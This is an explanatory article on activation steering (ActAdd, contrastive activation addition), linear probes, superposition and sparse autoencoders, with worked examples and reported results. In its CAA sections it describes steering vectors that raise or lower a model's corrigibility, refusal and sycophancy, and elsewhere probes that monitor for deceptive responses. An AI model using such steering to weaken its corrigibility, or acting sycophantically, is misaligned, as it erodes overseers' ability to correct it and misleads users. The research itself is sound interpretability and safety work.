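# Turning concepts into activation vectors and reading activations back into language

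## Activations, directions and the two translations

A large language model is a program that continues text. Between reading some text and proposing the next word, it computes many long lists of numbers called activations. These hold a lot of information that never appears in the output, but a person who looks at them sees only numbers. Researchers try to connect activations with ordinary language in two related ways. They turn a concept such as "weddings" into a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) and add it to the model's activations while the model writes, so that the output drifts towards weddings. They also work in the opposite direction, trying to describe in a sentence what a given activation represents.

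*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) presented activation addition, a method that turns words into vectors with very little compute, since it needs only the activations of two short prompts. In the same year, other researchers proposed translating activations back into language with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned parts. Later systems produce descriptions in full sentences. Deciding whether to believe those descriptions is harder, and depends on what an activation is and what it could mean to describe one.

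### From text to vectors

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and much of this research relies on the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "The cat slept because it was" makes six tokens in a typical vocabulary. A lookup table called the embedding then replaces each token with a vector of d numbers. The value of d varies by model. It is 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019), 1,600 in the largest, GPT-2-XL, and tens of thousands in some bigger models.

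The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads fetch information from other positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Neither of them replaces the vector that was there. They add to it:

h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l, t) is the residual stream, the vector at position t after layer l. It is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far, and every later layer takes its input from this stream. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

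In these models, only attention moves information between positions, and only from earlier positions to later ones. The vector at "cat" therefore depends on "The cat" and on nothing that follows. The vector at "it" starts as the same embedding in every text, and attention can then add the information that the text has mentioned a cat. A vector also depends on how many layers have processed it. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with no layers could learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so any use of the earlier context has to come from the layers.

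A sentence therefore has many activations, one for each layer and position. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers, so it computes 288 vectors of 1,600 numbers each for the six tokens above. Identifying one activation requires the text, the layer and the position, and with these fixed the result is stable. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) ran the same prompts under different hardware settings and found that the activations at the prompt differed only by small noise with no systematic direction. At 32-bit precision, they matched bit for bit across batch sizes in two model families.

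### Concepts as directions

A vector of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. In the residual stream, the individual entries have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the model's matrices to match, and get the same output. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions instead. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) did much to popularise the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction and that an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present. The best-known illustration comes from older word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

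A small example shows the arithmetic. It puts numbers to a two-concept case in Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. Let d = 2, and suppose a model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1 gives

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

We can measure how much "cat" the activation contains by projecting it onto the cat direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. This gives 2.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.6, but the correct strength is 2. The extra 0.6 comes from "happy", whose direction is not at right angles to "cat". Garg and colleagues call this interference. In this example, we can remove it by projecting onto (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to "happy" and gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2. Similarly, projecting onto (0, 1.25) gives the correct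 strength for "happy", 1. The best direction for reading a concept is therefore different from the direction along which the model writes it. To write more of a concept, we add its direction to the activation, as steering does in a real model. Adding another (0.6, 0.8) raises the "happy" reading from 1 to 2 and leaves the "cat" reading at 2.

Now suppose the model has a third concept, "night", along (0, 1). No vector in the plane apart from zero is at right angles to both "happy" and "night", so any reader for "cat" will also respond to at least one of them. Language models presumably have this problem all the time, since they seem to need many more concepts than they have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors named this arrangement superposition, and showed in tiny networks that it arises when each concept is rarely active, so that overlapping directions seldom interfere. Garg and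 colleagues worked out how many dimensions it requires. If at most k out of m concepts are active at once, the dimensions needed to read them all by projection grow roughly with the square of k, but only with the logarithm of m. Non-linear readers can manage with fewer, on the order of k log(m/k), so an activation can hold more information than projections can recover.

In practice, nobody knows the right reading vector beforehand, so researchers learn it from examples by training a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method on image networks. Researchers record the activations at one layer for many inputs with known labels, then fit a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. For a yes-or-no property, the probe computes w · h + b, where h is the activation, w the learned reading vector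 and b a constant, and a result above some threshold counts as a yes. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without changing it.

Probes have since become working tools. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) lists uses including detecting false statements, deceptive responses and requests that a model is about to refuse. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and the company has put such probes into its public Gemini service. Running them takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. When the researchers passed only the doubtful cases on to a full language model, the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone,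 at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team changed the probes' design. Each probe also tests for only one thing, which someone must choose in advance and have labelled examples for.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, on which every concept is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. Transformers arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some store the numbers they add along a spiral. The weak version has plenty of support, but the support is sensitive to how one defines the concept. The survey describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours"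 on the same activations reached 99%. A researcher who had tried only the first pair of labels would have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly. Word arithmetic is also less reliable than its fame suggests. One well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on one analogy test and below 30% on a larger one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) seems about right in concluding that transformers almost certainly do not represent all features linearly, but that directions are a usable approximation for many features.

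### The forward map and the inverse map

The first translation is a forward map F, which takes a text and returns a vector in R^d, the space of possible activations. The second is an inverse map G, which takes a vector in R^d and returns a text.

F: text → R^d        G: R^d → text

We can get F from the model itself by running it on the words x and recording the vector at the last token in a chosen layer l. Then F(x) = h(l, T), where T is the number of tokens in x. This takes one pass through the model and no training. Adding the vector to another run may not push the output towards x, but testing this takes little compute.

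The first steering vectors came from a more laborious kind of forward map, which required a new search for every sentence. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) started from a random vector for each target sentence and adjusted it by gradient descent, a step-by-step search, until adding it made the smallest GPT-2 as likely as possible to produce that sentence. They kept the model's weights frozen. This worked almost perfectly in the middle layers, with scores above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. The score was 34 at the embedding layer and under 7 just before the output. Averages of these vectors could also capture a style. Adding the difference between the averages for positive and negative restaurant reviews turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty".

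*Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) introduced REMEDI, which does the search once, by training a linear transformation on examples of text that should follow if a phrase such as "plays the oboe" were true of a person. REMEDI applies this transformation to the model's own activation for the phrase and adds the result to the activation of the person's name. Given only a first name, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, ranked the right occupation first among 28 in 5% of cases. With the REMEDI vector added, it did so in 66%. Activation addition, introduced later in 2023, needed no optimisation.

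Nothing so convenient exists for G, even though the text is in some sense still present in the activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, two different prompts almost surely never give exactly the same vector at the last token. Billions of comparisons across six models found no collision. The paper also recovers prompts exactly, using an algorithm that tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one reproduces the recorded vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. The algorithm needs the vectors at all positions, however. Recovery from a single vector is possible in principle, but the paper offers no efficient way to do it. Besides, people who read activations rarely need the input text, because they usually have it already. They want an account of how the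 model interpreted it.

Such accounts have no correct reference descriptions to be compared with. Someone training a program to caption photographs can pay people to write captions, but nobody can look at 1,600 numbers and write down what they mean. Running F on a large body of text yields as many pairs of texts and vectors as one likes, but none comes with a correct description of the vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, identify this as the core limitation of readers that learn from labelled examples. Researchers can train these readers only where they already know something about what the activation encodes, and must hope that the skill carries over to everything else.

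Similar texts are also hard to tell apart, because their vectors may differ very little, though Nikolaou and colleagues showed that they do differ. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that inputs sharing many features land close together, so that different cats form a "cat" region. A reader with any imprecision will confuse neighbouring vectors, and may fluently name the wrong cat. Each vector also has components along thousands of directions. In the same paper's example, the Matterhorn scores on tallness, symmetry, "pyramid" and "peak" together. A description of two or three sentences has to leave out most of these components, and the vector doesn't determine which ones are worth mentioning.

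### Three senses of "represents"

Even if a method translated activations into language without error, we would still have to specify which question it should answer. For example, Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J a prompt that began "Anita's law office serves the lower Eastern Shore", and the model went on to call her a nurse. The activation at "Anita" could be read as representing a lawyer, which fits the prompt, or a nurse, which fits the model's continuation.

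One may mean the input that the activation came from. In this *source* sense, the answer has to do with a law office, because the text was about one. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare ideas of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. Under the most permissive idea, which is similar to the source sense, a state represents anything it carries information about, as a heart rate represents excitement. They note that this idea leaves no room for error. An activation cannot misrepresent its source if representing the source only means depending on it.

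One may instead mean the concepts the model computes with. In this *concept* sense, the question is whether the model has computed that Anita is a lawyer and holds that fact in a form its later layers can use. Information can be present without being usable. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file as raw code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person would recognize the lion only in the photograph. The layers of an image classifier cannot add information about the image, but they can put it into a more convenient form. As they did so in ResNet-50, the error of Alain and Bengio's probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% late in the network.

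Finally, one may mean the activation's effect on later output. In this *effect* sense, the activation at "Anita" might well stand for a nurse if changing it changed the occupation the model names. A successful probe does not show that it would. Hernandez and colleagues warn that a model may encode a fact that has no influence on what it writes, so they trained REMEDI on its effects rather than on its accuracy as a classifier.

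A description of a single direction can also be right about what activates it but poor at predicting what amplifying it does, or the reverse. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a direction that is active mainly on sentences about business and finance, but amplifying it raises the probability of words to do with war. Both facts are needed to see that it promotes phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The team had a language model write descriptions of several thousand directions, either from the texts that activate them or from the words they promote. Descriptions based on texts were better at predicting which new texts would activate a direction, while descriptions based on promoted words were better at predicting the effect of amplifying it, often by wide margins.

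Vectors that point in unrelated directions can also have the same effect. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment that found 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, each of which steered a model towards writing code. If we describe vectors by their effects, all 800 might deserve the same description.

Each sense needs its own test. Checking a claim about the source against the text is quick and usually decisive. Testing a claim about effects requires intervening on the activation to see whether the output changes as the description implies. Auditors most want claims about the model's working concepts, but these are the hardest to check because nobody can observe those concepts directly. The evidence has to come from probes, interventions, and whether several imperfect methods agree.

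## Activation addition: from a pair of prompts to a vector (2023)

The simplest forward map runs a model on some words and records the vector at the last token. In activation addition, or ActAdd, Turner and colleagues instead keep the vectors at every position of the prompt, subtract those of a second, contrasting prompt, and add the difference to the activations of a new run. The user supplies the two prompts, a layer, and a number that sets the strength. The model's weights stay the same.

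### "Love" minus "Hate"

Suppose we want GPT-2-XL to continue "I hate you because" in an affectionate way. The procedure goes as follows.

1. Choose a prompt p₊ that has the desired property and a prompt p₋ that lacks it or has the opposite one. Here they are "Love" and "Hate".
2. Split both prompts into tokens and pad the shorter one with spaces. GPT-2 keeps "Love" whole but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so "Love" needs one space after it.
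3. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream at a chosen layer l. For this example the team used the point just before layer 6. They number the layers from 0, so six layers have run by then.
4. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position.
5. Multiply the result by a coefficient c, here 5.
6. Run the model on the user's prompt up to the same layer, add the scaled difference at the first positions, and let the remaining layers continue as usual.

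In the notation used so far, with h₊ and h₋ for the activations of the two contrast prompts, the altered stream is

h′(l, t) = h(l, t) + c × [h₊(l, t) − h₋(l, t)]

at each position t that the contrast prompts cover. All other positions keep their ordinary vectors.

GPT-2 receives a marker at the start of every text, and this marker takes up position 0 in all three runs. Later tokens cannot affect the marker's vector, so the subtraction gives zero there. The other two differences fall on "I" and "hate":

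h′(6, 1) = h(6, 1) + 5 × ["Love" − "H"]

h′(6, 2) = h(6, 2) + 5 × [space − "ate"]

Each word in square brackets stands for its activation at that point in the model. Nothing is added to the activations at "you" and "because". The model computes its next word from the vector at "because", which changes only when attention heads in later layers bring in information from the two altered positions.

Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued a prompt with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The team picked this pair from 30 attempts, partly to avoid profanity, and picked most of their other examples from three attempts each. They made another vector by subtracting the activations for a space from those for the opening words of a conspiracy theory about the September 11 attacks. When they added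 this vector before layer 23 with a coefficient of only 1, the model wrote that Barack Obama was born in a secret CIA prison.

### Tests on weddings, film reviews and toxic prompts

The team tested whether ActAdd is only a roundabout way of inserting an extra word into the prompt. They used a vector for "weddings" minus a space and measured perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower values mean better predictions.

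GPT-4 wrote essays on recent trends in the wedding industry and, for comparison, the shipping industry. The team then measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence with and without the vector, which they added before layer 16 with a coefficient of 1. The vector multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on wedding sentences and by 0.994 on shipping sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead gave 0.890 and 1.132. The two interventions helped about equally on wedding sentences, but the extra word raised perplexity on shipping sentences by 13%, while the vector left it almost unchanged. This is a fair test of whether the vector acts like an inserted word, but it is weaker evidence about prompting in general, because people usually write longer prompts to steer a model.

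Turner and colleagues later repeated the measurement on 300,000 web documents, half of which contained a word such as "bride" or "honeymoon". The more such words a document had, the more the vector improved the predictions, while predictions on unrelated documents stayed about as good. In a smaller sample, the vector made "bride" about five times as likely on average, and no common token became more than about 30% less likely. The tokens "OG" and "08" also became more likely for no obvious reason, though the team suspects superposition. On nearly 30,000 fill-in questions about general knowledge, the wedding vector barely changed how highly the model ranked the right answer.

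The team also tested where the effect comes from. The vector for "Anger" minus "Calm", recorded and added before layer 20, made GPT-2-XL abusive. When the team instead recorded the difference between the two words' embeddings, before any layer had run, and added it at layer 20, the completions were hardly angrier than usual. Recordings from before layer 2 had an intermediate effect, with insults in some completions and compliments in others. The layers before layer 20 evidently compute much of what makes the vector work. Random vectors of the same length as the anger vector left the text about as coherent as before, though they changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. GPT-2-XL seems to tolerate much noise in its activations while responding to particular directions.

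Adding a vector at the layer where it steers most strongly can also do the most damage. With the wedding vector added before layer 6, more than 90% of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it. Adding it at later layers had weaker effects. But at layers before about the ninth, the vector also made the shipping sentences harder to predict. Between layers 10 and 17, it improved predictions on wedding text without worsening predictions on the shipping sentences.

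The team also tried adding only the first n of the wedding vector's 1,600 entries, leaving the rest of the stream unchanged. They generated 100 completions for each of six prompts at each value of n. Turner had expected this to fail because a vector missing half its entries should point in a quite different direction. Instead, the number of wedding words rose fairly smoothly with n. This is less strange than it sounds, because a truncated vector can still point in a similar direction to the full one. If a vector's length is spread evenly over its entries, the cosine between the full vector and its first n entries is about √(n/1600), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Half the entries give a cosine of 0.71, and 1,120 entries give 0.84.

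For one prompt, though, adding only the first 1,120 entries of the vector produced more wedding words than adding all 1,600. The team took this as a sign that whatever the vector acts on is concentrated in certain entries, which would be surprising if individual entries have no special status. A reader suggested that the full vector was too strong. This seems likelier, because the test used a coefficient of 4 before layer 6, where strong additions are known to do harm. Varying both the coefficient and the number of entries would help to separate the two explanations.

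Later versions of the paper used larger models, OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, and standard benchmarks. In the sentiment test, the model had to continue IMDb film reviews with the opposite sentiment, and a trained classifier judged the result. In the toxicity test, it continued prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, and an automatic scorer rated each continuation between 0 and 1. Both tests used the contrast between love and hate. The paper measured disfluency as the perplexity of the continuation according to a separate GPT-3 model.

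| Test | Model | Unsteered | Steered | Disfluency, unsteered | Disfluency, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews turned positive | OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| Negative reviews turned positive | Llama 3 | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| Positive reviews turned negative | OPT | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| Positive reviews turned negative | Llama 3 | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |
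| Average toxicity | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Average toxicity | Llama 3 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

The vector shifted sentiment in every case, but the text usually became much less fluent. Turner and colleagues describe the shift from negative to positive as the best result to date. That claim rests on the 66.9% from Llama 3, a newer model than any that the competing methods used. On OPT, the competing method PREADD, which adjusts the output probabilities rather than the activations, turned 62.4% of negative reviews positive, though with a disfluency of 67. The toxicity results are more modest. ActAdd had the lowest toxicity score of the methods tried on OPT, where plain prompting raised toxicity to 0.200. On Llama 3, the vector lowered an already low score by only about a twentieth.

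### Why a coefficient of 2,000 can give readable text

Steering vectors make large changes to a model's activations. At a coefficient of 1, the vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" is roughly as long as the activations it is added to. The team usually used a coefficient of 10, so about ten elevenths of the stream at the altered positions came from the vector and the rest from the user's prompt. When they tried 2,000 on a prompt about a dead dog and a refused pay rise, GPT-2-XL still wrote grammatical English about the stress of being denied a job.

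The explanation lies in a step called LayerNorm. Attention heads and MLPs do not work on the residual stream directly. They receive a normalised copy of it:

LN(x) = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

A learned rescaling follows, which does not matter here. If we multiply x by any positive number, the numerator and the denominator grow by the same factor and the result does not change. For an altered position with original content h and steering vector v, we can therefore divide by c inside the brackets:

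LN(h + c v) = LN(h/c + v) ≈ LN(v) when c is large

So later layers do almost the same thing whether c is 200 or 2,000. In both cases they receive v at its normal size and almost none of the original content. The altered positions also stop changing, because whatever the later layers add to them is tiny compared with c v.

The other positions in the text keep their own content because attention also works on normalised vectors. However large the vector is at one position, the others receive only information computed from a normalised version of it. The model then computes the next word from the last of these other positions. A huge coefficient therefore overwrites only a few words of the prompt, which does little harm if the continuation doesn't depend on them.

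Large coefficients can still break the output. The vector for "I talk about weddings constantly" minus its negation worked at a coefficient of 4 but produced broken English at 100, and the team could not explain why. One reader suggested that the two sentences mean nearly the same thing, so their difference is an unnatural vector. The number of altered positions may also matter. In the dog example, the anger vector is two tokens long and overwrites only "Yesterday" and the comma after it. The wedding vector is long enough to overwrite six of the eight words in "I went up to my friend and said", which leaves the model very little to continue.

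### Failures, and whether the second prompt is needed

The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL speak French and did not find one. Their published attempt, "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is", led the model to explain in English that an "appelle" is a mare. A reader then got French-looking text out of the smallest GPT-2 by adding up 56 vectors, built from sentences that switch from English to French partway through. When the team tried the same method on GPT-2-XL, it worked with each vector scaled to 0.8 but not at 0.5. At 0.8, the additions probably supplied more than nine tenths of the content at the affected positions.

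The French was mostly nonsense, but the small model also produced nonsense when the reader gave it a French prompt, so the failure is hard to interpret. A short pair of prompts may not isolate French, or GPT-2 may know too little French for any vector to work. Turner and colleagues doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill.

Conditional instructions also failed. A vector meant to make the model follow every "goose" with a scream produced only garbled text. Some vectors that worked on one model failed on another. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France" made GPT-2-XL direct tourists to the Vatican, although slightly different wordings worked much less well. On the 13-billion-parameter version of the original Llama, this vector did not have the intended effect, and neither did the vectors for anger and for avoiding talk of people getting hurt.

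It is also unclear how much the contrasting prompt contributes. Subtracting its activations may help by removing a large component that different texts share and that has nothing to do with love or weddings. The team reports that adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate", before layer 10 and with a coefficient of 3, left GPT-2-XL as insulting as before. But a reader who compared 5 × Love with 5 × (Love − Hate) in a blind test found the first more loving 15 times and the second 12 times, with several ties. Each was more coherent 13 times. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 12 would occur about 70% of the time. The comparison gives no sign that subtracting "Hate" helped, though it is too small to exclude a moderate benefit. The team replied that they preferred pairs because of early tests on other prompts, for which they had no experiment to cite.

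### Averaging over hundreds of pairs

The prompts in a single pair also differ in ways unrelated to the intended concept. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling and number of tokens. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* by averaging over many pairs. The team, which included Turner, criticised ActAdd for working inconsistently across behaviours and for not being robust to different prompts. Some later papers cite the conference version as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), under the first author's former name.

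Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, uses multiple-choice questions. One of them asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, with answer A consenting and answer B refusing. The researchers run the model twice on the same question, once with "A" at the end and once with "B", and record the activation at that letter. They do this for N questions about the same behaviour and take the average difference:

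v(l) = (1/N) × Σ [h₊(l) − h₋(l)]

Here h₊ is the activation at the letter whose answer shows the behaviour, and h₋ is the activation at the other letter. If each difference is a common direction plus independent noise, averaging N pairs divides the noise by the square root of N, so 1,000 pairs reduce it to about a thirtieth. The team used between 290 and 1,000 pairs for each behaviour, which took under five minutes on a single graphics processor. They then added a multiple of v at every position after the user's prompt, whereas ActAdd alters only the first few positions.

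On new questions in the same format, the vectors mostly had a clear effect. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. The vector also added to the effect of written instructions. With a system prompt to be corrigible, the probability was 0.79 without the vector and 0.93 with it. When the model was steered on any of the seven behaviours, its probability of answering correctly on a general knowledge test stayed between 0.57 and 0.65, compared with 0.63 without steering.

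Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was an exception. Adding its vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. Changes in the model's choice of letter did not always match changes in what it wrote. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the refusal vector raised the probability of the refusing answer from 0.74 to 0.89, but GPT-4's rating of refusal in the model's free-form answers stayed at 4.62 out of 10. The sycophancy vector raised the rating of free-form answers from 0.58 to 1.26, even though it lowered the probability of choosing the sycophantic letter.

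Average effects can also hide what happens on individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built CAA vectors for 40 datasets and measured how the model's preference for the target answer changed on each question as they increased the multiplier. On several datasets, the preference moved in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions. They also found that the vectors often worked better when the target answer had a particular letter, even though they had balanced the letters in the training pairs. The favoured letter differed between datasets. Averaging removes noise that varies between pairs, but the resulting vector may still represent something other than the intended behaviour.

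### How far this is a map from concepts

The procedure takes a pair or set of prompts as input, not a concept, so a person has to choose words to stand for the concept. ActAdd can be very sensitive to this choice. "Anger" minus "Calm" works at a coefficient of 10, while " anger" minus "calm", in lower case and with a space before the first word, has little effect. The team checked whether the second vector was simply too short and found that it was not. A method that mapped concepts to vectors should give much the same result for both pairs. Some later systems generate a vector from a written description of the concept instead.

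Even hundreds of examples of a behaviour do not determine a single vector for it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven types of training prompt on 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. For the same behaviour, different prompt types gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. Successful steering with a vector therefore does not show that the model itself uses that direction for the concept. The ActAdd team similarly warns that GPT-2-XL need not have a "wedding" direction just because adding a certain vector makes it write about weddings. Steering gives good evidence about a vector's effects, but much weaker evidence about the concepts that the model computes with.

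The result also depends on where the vector is added. The team found that adding a wedding vector at the start, middle or end of a prompt produced an average of 0.70, 0.81 and 0.87 wedding words per completion, but adding it at the end broke the grammar, probably because no later positions were left to compensate for the change. The best layer also varied, with "Love" minus "Hate" working best early in the model and the conspiracy vector about halfway through. For Panickssery and colleagues and Tan and colleagues, by contrast, layer 13 of the smaller Llama 2 model suited nearly all of the behaviours they studied. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) finds that the best layers depend strongly on the concept, and that testing at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when a strong intervention exists at another. The earlier studies may agree partly because they used a uniform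 format, taking every vector from the letter at the end of a multiple-choice question.

In 2023 the only way to find out whether a vector worked was to try it. For ActAdd this usually meant searching over layers 6 to 24 and coefficients from 3 to 20. Researchers can now partly predict the outcome, for example from how closely the individual activation differences agree in direction before averaging. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that closer agreement goes with more reliable steering, and *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* uses a similar measure, computed from 500 differences per concept, to pick promising layers.

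*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores how accessible a concept is to linear methods at each layer. Across 130 cases, this score correlated with steering strength at 0.51 after controlling for layer depth, explaining about a quarter of the remaining variation. The size of the gap between positive and negative examples seems less informative. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between this gap and steering quality across 50 behaviours. A large average gap may help little if individual examples vary widely around it.

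Even at the right layer, a fixed coefficient can be too weak for one input and too strong for another. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) therefore tries to predict from the model's internal state whether a steering attempt will succeed, before the model has written its full answer. All of these predictions concern a concept that someone has already thought of and, in most cases, collected examples for, so they cannot be used to discover which other concepts a layer holds.

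## Why sparse autoencoders were proposed as the way back (2023)

In *Sparse Coding, for Mechanistic Interpretability and Activation Engineering* (2023), David Udell set out to use activation addition on the largest language models available, including Meta's Llama-2. It was hard to predict which additions would work, and each trial gave only a little information about the one vector it tested. Udell wanted "a window into which concepts the model represents internally", and at which layers. Sparse coding, an older technique for writing data as sums of a few parts from a large stock, seemed to offer a way to map activations back to concepts, the inverse of activation addition.

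With both maps, someone could identify the concepts in a layer, add any of them back as a steering vector, and eventually trace how the concepts in one layer produce those in the next. The post calls these possibilities wild speculation, but it describes sparse coding as about as important as activation engineering.

### Why the parts should be separable

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept is a direction, so reading an activation means finding which directions it contains and how strongly. Many neurons in language models are active on several unrelated kinds of text, a property called polysemanticity, so the simplest approach, treating each neuron as one concept, doesn't work for them.

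Udell explains this as a matter of economy, since any given text involves few concepts and a model that reserved a neuron for each one would leave most of its neurons idle most of the time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues had shown superposition appearing in stages in tiny networks that had to store five properties of differing importance in two dimensions. When the properties were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the two properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

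Real activation spaces can represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, but many standard methods cannot find that many directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, finds the directions along which the data vary most, but at most as many as the space has dimensions.

Having more concepts than dimensions also makes activations ambiguous, because different mixtures can give the same vector. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this by storing colours in a plane, with the three primary colours spread evenly around a circle:

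red = (1, 0)        green = (−0.5, 0.87)        blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

Equal amounts of all three primaries cancel out, so the vector (1/3, 0) could be a dark red, with red at strength 1/3 and nothing else, or a salmon pink, with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3 each. If we know that at most two primaries are ever present, it can only be the dark red. Under that restriction, every vector in this example has exactly one decomposition.

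Researchers hoped that language models meet a similar condition, with thousands of possible concepts but only a few active at any one position in a text. If so, a method that looks for the sparsest decomposition might recover the model's own concepts without anyone having to specify them.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which turns an activation h into m strengths, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild h from them. Usually m is several times larger than d. The simplest version is

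a = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each strength is zero or positive. W is a matrix with one reading vector for each feature, b is a list of constants, and f₁ to fₘ are the directions in the dictionary. All of these start out random. Training adjusts them on millions of recorded activations to reduce

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the feature strengths. The aim is to limit the number of active features, but that number changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Researchers penalise the sum instead.

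In the colour example, both decompositions of (1/3, 0) reconstruct it perfectly. The penalty is λ × 1/3 for the dark red and λ × (1 + 2/3 + 2/3) for the salmon, which is seven times as large, so the penalty selects the sparser decomposition.

The penalty also helps the autoencoder find the right directions. Suppose the dictionary contained (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) but not red, which is (1, 0). It could still build red by using both directions at strength 1, but the penalty would be 2λ. With red in the dictionary, the penalty would be only λ. This works only if every dictionary direction is kept at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by making its directions longer and its strengths smaller.

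The sparsity penalty also creates a weakness. If red and blue always occur together, their sum is (0.5, −0.87), and a single "purple" feature can represent it with a penalty of λ instead of 2λ. An autoencoder therefore favours single features for concepts that often occur together, whether or not the model represents them as one concept.

Even with the correct dictionary, the encoder makes mistakes. In this example, W uses the same three colour directions as the dictionary, and b is zero. For pure red, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into the correct strengths, 1, 0 and 0. For red and blue, both at strength 1, the readings are 0.5 for red, −1 for green and 0.5 for blue. The encoder's output then contains the right two colours, but each at only half its strength. No other choice of W works for every pair, for the same reason that no reader for "cat" could ignore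 both "happy" and "night".

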